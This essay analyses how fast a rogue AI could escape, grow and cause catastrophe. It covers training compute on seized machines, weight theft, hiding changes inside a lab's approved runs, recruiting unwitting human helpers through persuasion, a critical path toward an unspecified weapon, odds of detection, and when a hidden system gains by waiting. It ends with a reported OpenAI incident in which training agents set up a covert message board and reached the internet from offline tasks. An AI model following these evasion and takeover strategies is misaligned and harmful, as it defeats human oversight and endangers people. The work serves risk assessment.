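| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience (2025) | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Marin 535B (2026, planned) | Data centre | 535 billion | 18.75 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
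| A leading model of 2025 | Data centre | Not public | Not public | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

The open research project Marin shows how long training takes even with proper hardware. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, expected the main part of training its 535-billion-parameter model to take about three months. The training run used 11 of Nvidia's large rack systems, each with 72 chips, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026).

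### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the leading models. Their training compute had been growing 20-fold a year, against about 5-fold for the leading models, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubted that the 20-fold growth would last that long, mainly because of how much hardware it would take.

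The biggest volunteer computing project in history was Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research. Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home's peak capacity, used for 100 days, would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about 30 billion dollars, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run as large as any in 2025. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that networks for training models over the internet could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, but are unlikely to catch up with the leading developers this decade.

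The largest data centres keep growing too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first in November, at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at about 946. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site in May 2026 had the computing power of 760,000 H100s, and that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024. The Covenant run's 160 chips were equivalent to perhaps 400 H100s.

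A rogue AI might have more than that. The email fraud described earlier could pay to rent 17,000 chips. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, and scattered training was 63 percent as efficient as usual, the AI could repeat a run of Marin's size in about a week. The new model would almost certainly be worse than the one that escaped, so the system would gain nothing from it. A run the size of a leading 2025 model would take nearly four years on the same chips. With 160,000 chips, or 1 percent of those running at the end of 2025, it would take almost five months, and the chips could do little else in that time.

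Those figures are generous, because nobody has shown that these methods work on thousands of sites at once. Training from scratch on seized machines could matter over years, but it can't produce a leap in capability within hours.

### Cheaper ways to improve

Instead of training a new model from scratch, a system could fine-tune its existing weights, meaning train them a little further on chosen examples. After the main Covenant run, Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 14.8 billion tokens, a little over 1 percent of the original amount. The resulting model could hold a conversation and handle texts four times as long. By the same rule of thumb, 64 H100s in one data centre could do that much training in about three days. Fine-tuning on examples mostly helps a model use what it has already learned, so it is a poor way to make a system much more capable than it was at the start.

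Reinforcement learning probably offers more. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is inference and doesn't require machines to exchange data with each other. They can even use a version of the model that is a few updates old while they download the latest one.

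This kind of training suits scattered machines unusually well. Epoch AI describes the INTELLECT-2 run, in which more than 800 machines helped produce attempts for training a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines doing inference used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. At 16 bytes per parameter, updating the weights would need about 512 gigabytes of memory, which fits in one server with eight H100s.

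It may also be the most important kind of training at present, because developers rely on it to make reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI ability has risen by 14 points a year since those models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. A rogue AI with a few good servers and many weaker machines could therefore copy part of what the leading developers do, at least on tasks such as mathematics and programming that a program can score. But it is uncertain how far this scales over the internet, and INTELLECT-2's larger successor was trained in a data centre.

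An escaped system can improve the software around its model without any training. It can write better tools, keep better notes, divide work more sensibly among its copies and check results before using them. These improvements can reach every copy within minutes, so they are the quickest way for the system to become more capable. For instance, a good script for installing new copies might have prevented many of the failures in the Palisade tests. But such software helps mainly where the model already has most of the necessary skill.

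The system could also wait for someone else to release a better model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on one consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models. The system could download such a model the day it came out, with no risk and no training cost. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between open and closed models nearly vanished in 2024 but opened again in 2025. So this source of improvement depends on companies, many of them Chinese, that may stop publishing their best work.

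The new model might not share the rogue AI's aims, so the rogue AI could use it only for particular jobs and keep the important decisions for itself. But if the new model were much more capable, the rogue AI would have trouble checking its work, the same problem human developers already face.

Stealing the weights of a stronger model could bring the largest single gain. A system six months behind the best laboratory would catch up in the time it took to copy the weights and find chips to run them. But it would have fewer chips than the laboratory and no way of making the next version. To keep up, it would have to repeat the theft after every major advance, against a company that now knew it was a target.

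### Staying inside the laboratory

A system that stayed inside a leading laboratory would avoid the main obstacles to training. Distance alone doesn't make training hard. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could spread one enormous run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart by building dedicated fast links between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) accordingly distinguishes training across a large company's own sites from training by a community over the open internet. A system inside the laboratory would have those links, hundreds of thousands of similar chips, the training software, the data and staff to repair whatever breaks.

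If one of the AI systems that already help build the next model began to pursue its own aims, it would also have access to the research itself. It wouldn't need to hijack outside computers, because the company would be supplying the chips and asking it to improve AI. The feedback described by the self-improvement equation is most likely to become strong in this setting, which is also closest to what people who expect foom have in mind. This helps explain why METR ranked the danger from AI research inside a developer above that from rogue replication.

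To get these advantages, the system would have to stay where people can switch it off, so its success would depend on going unnoticed. A large unexplained training run would be difficult to hide in a company where every team wants more chips. Small changes to an already approved run would be much harder to spot, especially if AI agents wrote and reviewed most of the code.

Even there, reaching catastrophic capability within hours seems unlikely, because a full training run takes weeks or months. A timeline of months is much more plausible, since the company would be training its next model anyway.

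### When everyone else improves too

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye. The rate is about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches the score and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. A rogue AI that only kept the machines it had could therefore do more with them every year, if it could switch to newer models.

The 13-fold figure describes prices, so the system wouldn't gain all of it. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper and when companies accept lower profits, and neither speeds up chips the system already controls. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both effects in *The Price of Progress*. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), they were left with about a 3-fold improvement a year from better methods. At that rate, a fixed set of chips could do about 9 times as much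 work at the same level of capability after two years.

Estimates of how quickly the compute needed for *training* falls vary more widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* collects several estimates of around 3-fold to 4-fold a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests the rate might be 60-fold for reaching a level that someone has already reached, though a discussion of that essay gives reasons to think the figure is too high. If a rogue AI's network stayed the size of Covenant's, the AI would need about 6 years of progress at 3-fold a year before it could train a model as good as a leading one from 2025, but less than 2 years at 60-fold.

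The leading laboratories get the same improvements in method and also buy more chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. If better methods triple what each chip can do in a year, and a laboratory quadruples its chips, its capacity grows 12-fold while that of a rogue population with a fixed number of chips grows 3-fold. A population that starts with 1 percent of the laboratory's capacity would have 0.25 percent after a year and about 0.06 percent after two.

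Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, similarly argues that open models are less threatening than they appear because the leading models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of capability. Defenders who use the leading models therefore keep an advantage in both skill and numbers. But a rogue AI could target hospitals and water companies, which are slow to update their defences.

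A rogue AI gains on the laboratories while its population is growing faster than theirs. At the 39 percent a month in the earlier example, its population would grow about 50-fold in a year, far more than a laboratory's does. It could also catch up abruptly by stealing weights or by switching to an unusually good open model when a developer publishes one. It starts to fall behind once it runs short of chips or money, and falls behind fastest if it has to keep its original weights while everyone else moves to new ones.

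A system that falls behind the best laboratory could still be harmful, because some dangerous abilities may require a fixed level of skill, however far ahead that laboratory is. A system that can't do something in 2026 might manage it in 2028 by running a newer open model on the same chips. By then many people could run that model too, and defenders would have had two years to prepare.

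## From control of computers to catastrophic harm

An AI system could control a million computers and still have no way of killing anyone. Turning that control into deaths or lasting power takes work in the physical world, and researchers have studied the length of this stage less than that of any other. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody is trying to estimate how long capable AI would need to develop particular physical technologies. The best evidence is how long similar work takes people, and how much of that time they spend waiting.

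### Disruption, mass killing and lasting control

An AI system could shut down or misuse power grids, banks or hospitals through networks alone. In December 2015, intruders cut power to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine after spending over six months inside the power companies' networks. AI could greatly shorten that preparation, since GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into a simulated company network in as little as five hours. But Ukrainian operators restored power within about six hours, partly by working the switches by hand. To kill very large numbers of people, an attack would have to deprive them of water, heat or medicine for weeks despite repair crews' efforts.

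To carry out a mass killing, an AI system would need a weapon, new or existing, and someone or something to use it. It would not have to survive the attack, and it would need no plan for the aftermath if it were indifferent to its own future or following the orders of a person who wanted the deaths.

Lasting control is much harder. The system has to stay in charge for years against people who want to remove it, and it needs power stations, chip factories and repair crews to keep its computers running.

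Lasting control involves all five steps in the table below. Mass killing is possible without the last step, and disruption may require only access to the right networks.

| Step | What it needs | How long it takes people | What could shorten it | Whether the system can skip it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting presence | Copies in several places that survive a clean-up | Months | Faster break-ins, many copies | Yes, for a single quick attack |
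| Funds | Money for staff, premises and equipment | Years of trading, or one large theft | Theft | Yes, if it has nothing to buy |
| People who act for it | Hands, signatures and legal identities | Weeks to hire someone | Good pay, many conversations at once | Only where machines already do the physical work |
| Access to laboratories, weapons or infrastructure | Premises, equipment and materials | Months to years | Using a business that already has them | Yes, if network access is enough |
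| Survival without the human economy | Power, chips and repairs without human workers | Nobody has done it | Robots | Yes, if it needn't outlast the attack |

Access may be the slowest step. Money probably isn't, given how much a single theft can bring in. Damon Binder notes in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* that most factories take one to two years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which is about the fastest anyone manages. Standard machinery arrives within weeks, but some specialised equipment takes over a year.

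The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises, trained scientists and several years to work on biological and chemical weapons. Yet as far as anyone knows, its biological attacks killed nobody, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed a little over a dozen people. Lack of skill explains much of this failure, and a very capable AI system would add that skill. The cult's record is therefore better evidence about how long the practical work takes than about whether an AI system would fail at it.

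### Finding people to help

The people who act for an AI system don't need to know what they are doing. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a fictional scenario by Clymer, who also worked on METR's analysis of rogue replication, describes young laboratory workers who wear cameras, take instructions through earphones, and believe they have joined a promising medical start-up. Recruiting them takes a salary and a plausible story, and companies that hire remotely already rely on both.

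Some helpers would be harder to persuade, such as an official who has to approve something or a colleague who has begun to have doubts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight paid hours. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

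In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they can send. They answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. A model limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. A model might therefore lose its advantage on the telephone, where it would have to speak at a human pace.

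The models' effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and his co-authors contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. A system that needed someone's help for months would have to keep talking to them, though that would take very few resources.

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, and giving away pennies is a much smaller step than breaking the law for a stranger. But the study measured average effects, and a recruiter needs only the few most willing people. If 10,000 copies of the system held conversations of 14 minutes, the median length in the first experiment, they could finish a million conversations in about 23 hours. If one person in 100,000 agreed to help, the system would have ten helpers by the next day. The other 999,990 people would have refused, and some of them would report it. A careful recruiter would approach far fewer people,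 more slowly.

### A critical path with invented numbers

In project planning, the critical path is the longest chain of steps that must be done in sequence. It sets the shortest time in which the project can finish, so speeding up a step outside it doesn't make the project finish sooner.

Part of each step is thinking, which a system can do faster than a person, and the rest is waiting for deliveries, experiments or people. If step i takes a person tᵢ days of thinking and pᵢ days of physical time, and the system thinks s times as fast as a person, the total time is

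T = the largest value, over all chains of steps, of the sum of (tᵢ / s + pᵢ)

As s grows, the thinking time shrinks towards zero and T approaches the largest sum of the physical times.

The following example involves an unspecified weapon and invented durations. It assumes that the AI system already has money and that nothing goes wrong.

| Step | Can begin | Thinking | Physical time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
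| Design | At once | 60 days | None |
| Hire people through a front company | At once | 10 days | 20 days |
| Equip premises | After hiring | 10 days | 80 days |
| Test the design | After design and equipping | 40 days | 80 days |
| Produce and use the weapon | After testing | 10 days | 50 days |

If the system thinks at human speed, hiring, equipping, testing and production take 300 days. The design doesn't add to the total, because it takes 60 days and the premises won't be ready for 120. If the system thinks ten times as fast as a person, the total falls to 237 days. If all its thinking is instant, the total falls to 230 days, a saving of less than a quarter.

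A clever system could reduce the physical time too. It might hire a company that already has the right premises, which could cut the time spent equipping them from 80 days to 10. It might also replace three-quarters of its tests with computer simulation, as the system in Clymer's story tries to do, and cut testing from 80 days to 20. The project would then take 100 days. Here, intelligence saves much more time by finding a shorter route than by getting through the same steps faster.

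To shorten the timeline from 100 days to a few days, we would have to assume instead that the physical means already exist and the system can use them remotely. It might gain control of someone else's weapon, or deceive the people who command one. In Clymer's story, the system imitates a military commander's voice, gives valid authentication codes, and starts a war between the United States and China with one call. The system then needs no time for hiring, equipping, testing or production, only for the deception.

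How plausible it is that an AI system could use military weapons to cause a catastrophe depends on how armed forces protect those weapons and who has to approve their use. Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily get round a rule that two people must turn a key. But if there were a way to take control of the weapons, a system of roughly human ability might be able to use it. The most plausible catastrophe within hours therefore doesn't involve rapid self-improvement ("foom").

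The example optimistically assumes that the first round of tests succeeds, but real projects fail and start again. If each round had an even chance of success, the system would need two rounds on average, which would add 80 days to the plan even if the system thought instantly. It could avoid the wait by testing several designs at once in separate laboratories, but more people would then have a chance to notice something odd.

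### Replacing the people who keep the computers running

An AI system that caused mass killing could destroy itself, because people do most of the work that keeps it running. Power stations need fuel and repairs, chips wear out, and the factories that make new ones depend on mines, chemical plants and transport. To keep running without people, the system would first need another way to do their work.

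In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss self-sufficient AI, Cotra's term for AI that could keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on the labour of tens of millions of people. Lee thinks that number would be hard to reduce to thousands, because the last human tasks are scattered. If the system needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the one percent of the job that the machines can't.

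An AI could control people without killing them, and human rulers have always depended on the labour of those they ruled. Timothy Lee thinks AI could direct a whole society of workers through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. A ruler that needs tens of millions of workers is exposed to strikes and sabotage, so its control lasts only as long as they obey. Cotra's concern begins before AI is fully self-sufficient, when it needs only thousands or hundreds of people. It could then manage with volunteers or coerced workers.

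Cotra puts the probability of self-sufficient AI within 10 years above one half. Timothy Lee puts the probability within 20 years below 10 percent, and his median is 50 years. They agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is their software, which better AI would fix, while Lee points to hands, batteries and repairs. Six years ago, Lee visited a company that makes simple delivery robots and thought they were about to be everywhere. The robots worked well, but they still aren't widespread.

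### How fast robots and factories could multiply

Suppose Cotra is right about the software. The remaining limit is how fast machines can build more machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates this from input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other. Making steel takes ore and electricity, and making machinery takes steel. If robots and computers do all the work, and the economy puts everything it makes into further growth, these tables imply a maximum growth rate. With factories running nearly all the time, Binder's first article puts it at about 0.79 a year. The doubling time is

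ln(2) / 0.79 = 0.88 years

or between ten and eleven months. Construction delays and some spending on people's needs would lengthen it, to about 20 months if the economy reinvested half of its output. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought also arrived at about a year in their 2025 work on what they call an industrial explosion.

The calculation describes an economy that already consists mostly of mines, machine shops and construction. Today's economy makes far more consumer goods and services, so it would have to convert first. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models that conversion and finds that energy output couldn't double within the first two years of full automation. With half of output reinvested and a half-year construction delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at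 most, since most are in use or are houses.

*The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimates that better production methods could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months once the economy had switched to them. Energy would still limit growth, since *The AI industrial explosion part 4* finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

These rates give a rough idea of how long it would take to replace Cotra's tens of millions of people. Forty million people, each working 2,000 hours a year, work as many hours as about 9 million robots running around the clock. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If 10,000 of them were good enough, reaching 9 million would take just under ten doublings. That is almost ten years at one doubling a year, or between three and seven years at Binder's faster rates.

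A rogue AI would expand more slowly than an economy that was trying to grow. Binder assumes that a whole country takes part, but a rogue system would have only what it could divert. In a simplified version of the model, investors put 0.1 percent of national output a year into a fully automated sector, which takes about twelve years to match the rest of the economy. For the United States, 0.1 percent of output is roughly 30 billion dollars a year, or twenty thefts as large as the one from Bybit. The system wouldn't need to match the whole economy to keep itself running, but it would have to build mines, power stations and factories without anyone stopping it. This would be much easier if companies were already building robots for their own reasons.

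Several people doubt the estimate. A commenter on Binder's first article thought chip production would be the main bottleneck, because the industry is so complex that extra money may not make up for its long lead times. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the total to hold it back, but admitted to not having studied them in detail. Timothy Lee adds that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories using textbooks, since much of what the staff know isn't written down. Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who remarked that Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but does little to establish how likely it is.

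Cotra also mentions a route that avoids ordinary industry. Very capable systems might direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves and could replace mines and factories. Bacteria can double in well under an hour, so physics doesn't limit self-copying machinery to doubling once a year. A system with such machines might become self-sufficient within weeks. But it would first have to invent them through experiments, and nobody has a sound basis for estimating how long that would take.

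### Whether a sudden leap is necessary

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. In Bostrom's account, a fast takeoff makes such a lead likely because a single project could pull far ahead of the others. A takeover may still be possible without a fast takeoff.

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, disputed this in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). He argued that a system needs only enough advantage to overcome the defences it faces. It might reach that level in one field, such as hacking, persuasion or weapons research, while remaining ordinary in others. It could also get there gradually, or because people gave it power for commercial reasons. Sotala used the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead that is enough to endanger society but not to dominate it completely.

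A system that improves slowly could therefore still become dangerous, though defenders would have more time to strengthen what it has to overcome.

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, that AI systems no cleverer than people could also win if they rivaled humanity in population and resources. They might not have to win a war. In the podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Carl Shulman describes systems that threaten mass destruction, or offer technology to countries that cooperate with them. The systems would need a working weapon to back up such a threat, but they wouldn't need a robot economy if enough governments gave in and kept the power stations running.

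Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, argued in 2019 that even a modest lead could be decisive in a slow takeoff. The leader's advantage depends on how far its technology is ahead of everyone else's, and a lead of the same length creates a larger gap when progress is faster. If technology advanced 30 times as fast as it does today, a one-year lead would equal 30 years of progress at the present pace, about the gap between the aircraft of 1914 and those of 1944. Binder makes a similar point about industry. If an economy doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production.

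In a later essay, Kokotajlo used the Spanish conquest of Mexico as a precedent. Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519 with several hundred soldiers, better weapons and no hope of large reinforcements. The Aztec capital fell a little over two years later. Local allies did much of the fighting, and smallpox killed a large part of the population, so historians disagree about how much the weapons contributed. Cortés exploited divisions among his opponents, which a rogue AI could also try to do, but the conquest still took him years.

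The United States is a counterexample, because it was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to rule the world. It had few bombs at first, a tired population and little wish to fight another war. An AI system might have fewer scruples, but a four-year lead in the most powerful weapon yet made doesn't automatically bring control.

Kokotajlo's argument applies much better to a leading laboratory, or an AI system hidden inside one, than to a system on scattered machines, which starts out behind the leading laboratories. Sotala's argument applies in both cases, because a system only has to overcome the defences of the target it chooses.

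### Three scenarios and their dates

The published scenarios combine these steps into stories, and they disagree about which one sets the pace.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI system, Sable, becomes dangerous mostly through the speed and depth of its thought. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable runs on 200,000 chips for 16 hours. In that time it has as many thoughts as a person could put into words in fourteen thousand years. It later builds a second system that specialises in biomedicine, and a pandemic follows in several waves.

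*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a note on the book's website, describes this as an especially slow scenario and says Sable could plausibly have improved itself straight to superintelligence, skipping the middle of the story. *Resources for Part II*, on the same site, explains that the story isn't a prediction and that many other paths lead to the same end.

A system that can choose among several plans will tend to pick a fast one, so an estimate based on a single plan is an upper limit on the time needed, if the plan's durations are right. But having many plans doesn't guarantee that any of them is fast. If every available plan needs three months of experiments, the system will need at least three months, however many plans it has.

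Clymer's story has dates, although he says it isn't a prediction either. The system takes control of its developer's data centres in March 2026 and has a weapon for mass killing about four months later. Clymer calls the delays in laboratory experiments the system's biggest bottleneck. By January 2027 only 3 percent of humanity is alive. Even then the system relies on human helpers, and robots don't outnumber them until 2031, so it takes about five years to become independent of people. Both delays occur even though the system already thinks a hundred times as fast as a human expert.

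*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, an independent writer's alternative to AI 2027, assumes weaker and more numerous AI systems than the original. Rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 after a company publishes a capable model's weights. Only 3 percent of them have destructive goals, and they can't seriously help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. In 2027 a stronger model leaks, and a terrorist group uses it to develop a disease, which takes several months because of poor equipment and the limits of laboratory work. A pandemic breaks out in August, though the timeline leaves open whether the group or careless researchers caused it.

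| Scenario | Control of computers | Mass deaths | Independence from people | What does most of the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No date | No date | No date | Superior thinking |
| Clymer | March 2026 | Mid-2026 | 2031 | Secret laboratories and a war between states |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | From mid-2026 | August 2027 | Not reached by early 2028 | A leaked model in human hands |

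Both dated scenarios allow a few months for laboratory work. Their agreement is weak evidence, since neither writer measured anything and Clymer says he hadn't seriously studied biology since high school.

Some of their dates have now passed. In Clymer's story, AI was writing almost all of its developer's code by October 2025. Anthropic reported something close to that for May 2026, so the story was perhaps half a year or more too early. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* predicted that the first AI capable of replicating on its own would arrive in early 2026. That prediction was close, judging by how well Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, did in Palisade's easy tests.

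The timeline also expected about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026, a fifth of them working in cyberwarfare, with governments openly hunting them. Nobody has reported anything like that. A few hidden copies might exist, but 100,000 would be hard to miss. AIs gained the ability to replicate roughly when the timeline expected, but no such population has appeared, perhaps because few people have tried to start one and agents still earn too little to pay for more copies. The timeline's dates for 2027 are probably too early as well, except for the pandemic, which needs only a strong model and a group of people willing to misuse it.

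## How a slower course changes the risk

A rogue AI that needed four months to prepare a weapon, or ten years to build enough robots, would have to go unnoticed, or at least unstopped, for all that time. Some people find this reassuring. Others think a slow takeover would be harder to notice than a fast one and no easier to reverse. The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence for both views, because AI agents took unauthorised actions, sometimes for weeks, inside organisations that employ people to watch for this.

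### What people could do with the time

A system that needed only ten hours to reach catastrophic capability might get there before anyone read a log. If it needed two years, it would have to rent machines, hire people and move money month after month, and each of these acts would give a bank, a cloud provider or a suspicious employee a chance to detect it.

A slower course also leaves time for failed attempts. If a moderately capable system tries to take over and fails, people learn what to guard against before a stronger system exists. This only works if weak systems try, and a system that could predict its own failure would hold back, so the warnings would come mostly from careless systems.

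In a slower takeoff, several developers have models of similar strength, and defenders can use these models to find flaws, read logs and search for copies of the AI system that took over. This protection would be much weaker if the defenders' models cooperated with the systems they were monitoring.

Defenders can also use the time to fix weaknesses. The economist Samuel Hammond, quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that human delays between model releases have given researchers time to test each new model and everyone else time to adapt. Hammond expects that once companies fully automate AI research, a leap as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 will come at least every 24 hours instead of every three to six months. That is hard to reconcile with training runs that last weeks, but shorter delays would leave less time to adapt even if progress were much slower than he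 expects. A hospital that takes a year to replace its old software will face attackers one model generation ahead if a generation lasts a year, and four generations ahead if a generation lasts three months.

### The chance of discovery

Suppose people have a chance p of discovering the system in any given month. The chance that they discover it within n months is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for repeated attempts at a hard problem. Over two years, this comes to 92 percent if the monthly chance is 10 percent, and 21 percent if it is 1 percent. The table adds an even lower monthly chance and some other durations, including the four months it takes to prepare a weapon in Clymer's story.

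| Monthly chance of discovery | Within 10 hours | Within 4 months | Within 2 years | Within 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.15% | 34% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.014% | 4% | 21% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 0.0014% | 0.4% | 2% | 11% |

Nobody would discover a ten-hour takeover in time at any of these rates. If the takeover lasts months or years, how well people watch matters as much as how long they have. They are less likely to discover it in two years at a 1 percent rate than in four months at 10 percent.

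The formula assumes that defenders have the same, independent chance of finding the system each month, which is unrealistic. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that their tools can detect this kind of activity. If the tools can, the defenders have a 20 percent chance of finding the system each month, and if not, they have no chance. The chance of finding it in the first month is still 10 percent, as before, but the chance over two years is about 50 percent instead of 92 percent. If the defenders find nothing for a year, the probability that their tools can't detect the system rises to about 94 percent, and the chance of finding it in the thirteenth month falls to 1.3 percent. A year without a detection is therefore weak evidence that no such system is present.

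Growth helps the defenders, because each new copy is another chance of detection. If each copy independently has a 0.1 percent chance a month of exposing the whole population, the monthly chance of exposure is about 10 percent with 100 copies and 63 percent with 1,000. A population growing at 39 percent a month, as in the earlier example, would go from 100 to 1,000 copies in seven months. But copies with the same weights and habits aren't independent, so a tool that fails to recognise one will probably fail to recognise the rest.

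Finding the system also doesn't guarantee its removal. Whoever sees the activity has to realise what it is, someone with authority has to act, and the clean-up has to reach every copy. If only half of all discoveries led to lasting removal, and the system otherwise carried on as before, a 10 percent chance of discovery would mean a 5 percent chance of removal. The two-year figure would fall from 92 percent to 71 percent. In practice, a failed clean-up would change the later odds, because people would search harder and the surviving copies would be the ones the first search had missed.

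### Why more time might not help

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a hostile AI might wait years before acting against people. Because it doesn't age, a delay that would defeat a human conspirator would hardly set it back. Meanwhile it could gather resources and trust until people relied on it for infrastructure, security and major decisions. Yampolskiy thinks resistance would by then be negligible.

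Waiting for decades would be difficult for a system in hiding. If its chance of being discovered were 1 percent each month, it would have a 9 percent chance of lasting twenty years undiscovered. At 0.1 percent each month, that chance would be 79 percent. Waiting that long makes sense only for a system that is almost undetectable, or for one that works openly, doing a job people gave it and doing it well. The second kind is more worrying because there would be no stolen machines or strange payments to find.

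A system that cared only about succeeding eventually would gain by waiting another month if

(1 − p) · S_next > S_now

S_now is the system's chance of success if it acts today, S_next is its chance if it is still undetected in a month and acts then, and p is the chance that it is caught during that month. Suppose p is 10 percent. If waiting would raise the chance of success from 10 to 12 percent, the system should wait, because its chance after allowing for detection is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 percent. If waiting would raise it from 50 to 52 percent, the system should act now, because the same calculation gives only 46.8 percent. With p at 1 percent, it should wait in both cases. Better detection therefore pushes a patient system to act earlier, when it is weaker. That lowers its overall chance of success, though it may also bring forward an attempt.

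A system running on scattered machines has another reason to act quickly, because the leading laboratories would probably build more capable systems. A system inside a laboratory could wait longer if it expected its successors to share its aims.

Harm could also build up without any dramatic act. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which one event causes the catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't withstand a shock it would once have survived. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence because institutions no longer need their work. Most of this could happen without any AI system acting against its overseers. But a system that did act against them would be harder to stop if years of outages and fraud had already exhausted the institutions responsible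 for stopping it, especially if everyone had treated each incident as unrelated to the others.

Growing dependence would also make discovery less likely. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and digital investigation. They found that as agents prove useful, people check the results less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Suppose the monthly chance of discovery starts at 10 percent and shrinks by a tenth of its value each month as people relax. The chance of discovery is then 61 percent over two years and never exceeds about 64 percent, however long the system runs, so extra time alone doesn't guarantee discovery.

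Copies may also change over the months. As with the text-file agents described earlier, the versions that defenders fail to remove are left to spread. Shared weights limit how much the copies can differ, unless someone trains the model further while the unwanted behaviour is going on, as happened at OpenAI.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs in May 2026. The agents practised in separate, closed-off virtual computers, but many of them fetched software from the same internal service. On 12 May, an agent left a note in that service asking for a file it needed but couldn't get. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to leave their own, turning the service into an unplanned message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet from tasks that were supposed to be offline,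 partly by using information on the board.

An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the board again, and to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the service and brought it down. Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator rights, took the service offline and closed the known gaps. Rebuilding it accidentally wiped the board. The leaders of the response didn't know that the board existed or what it meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new board in a different way.

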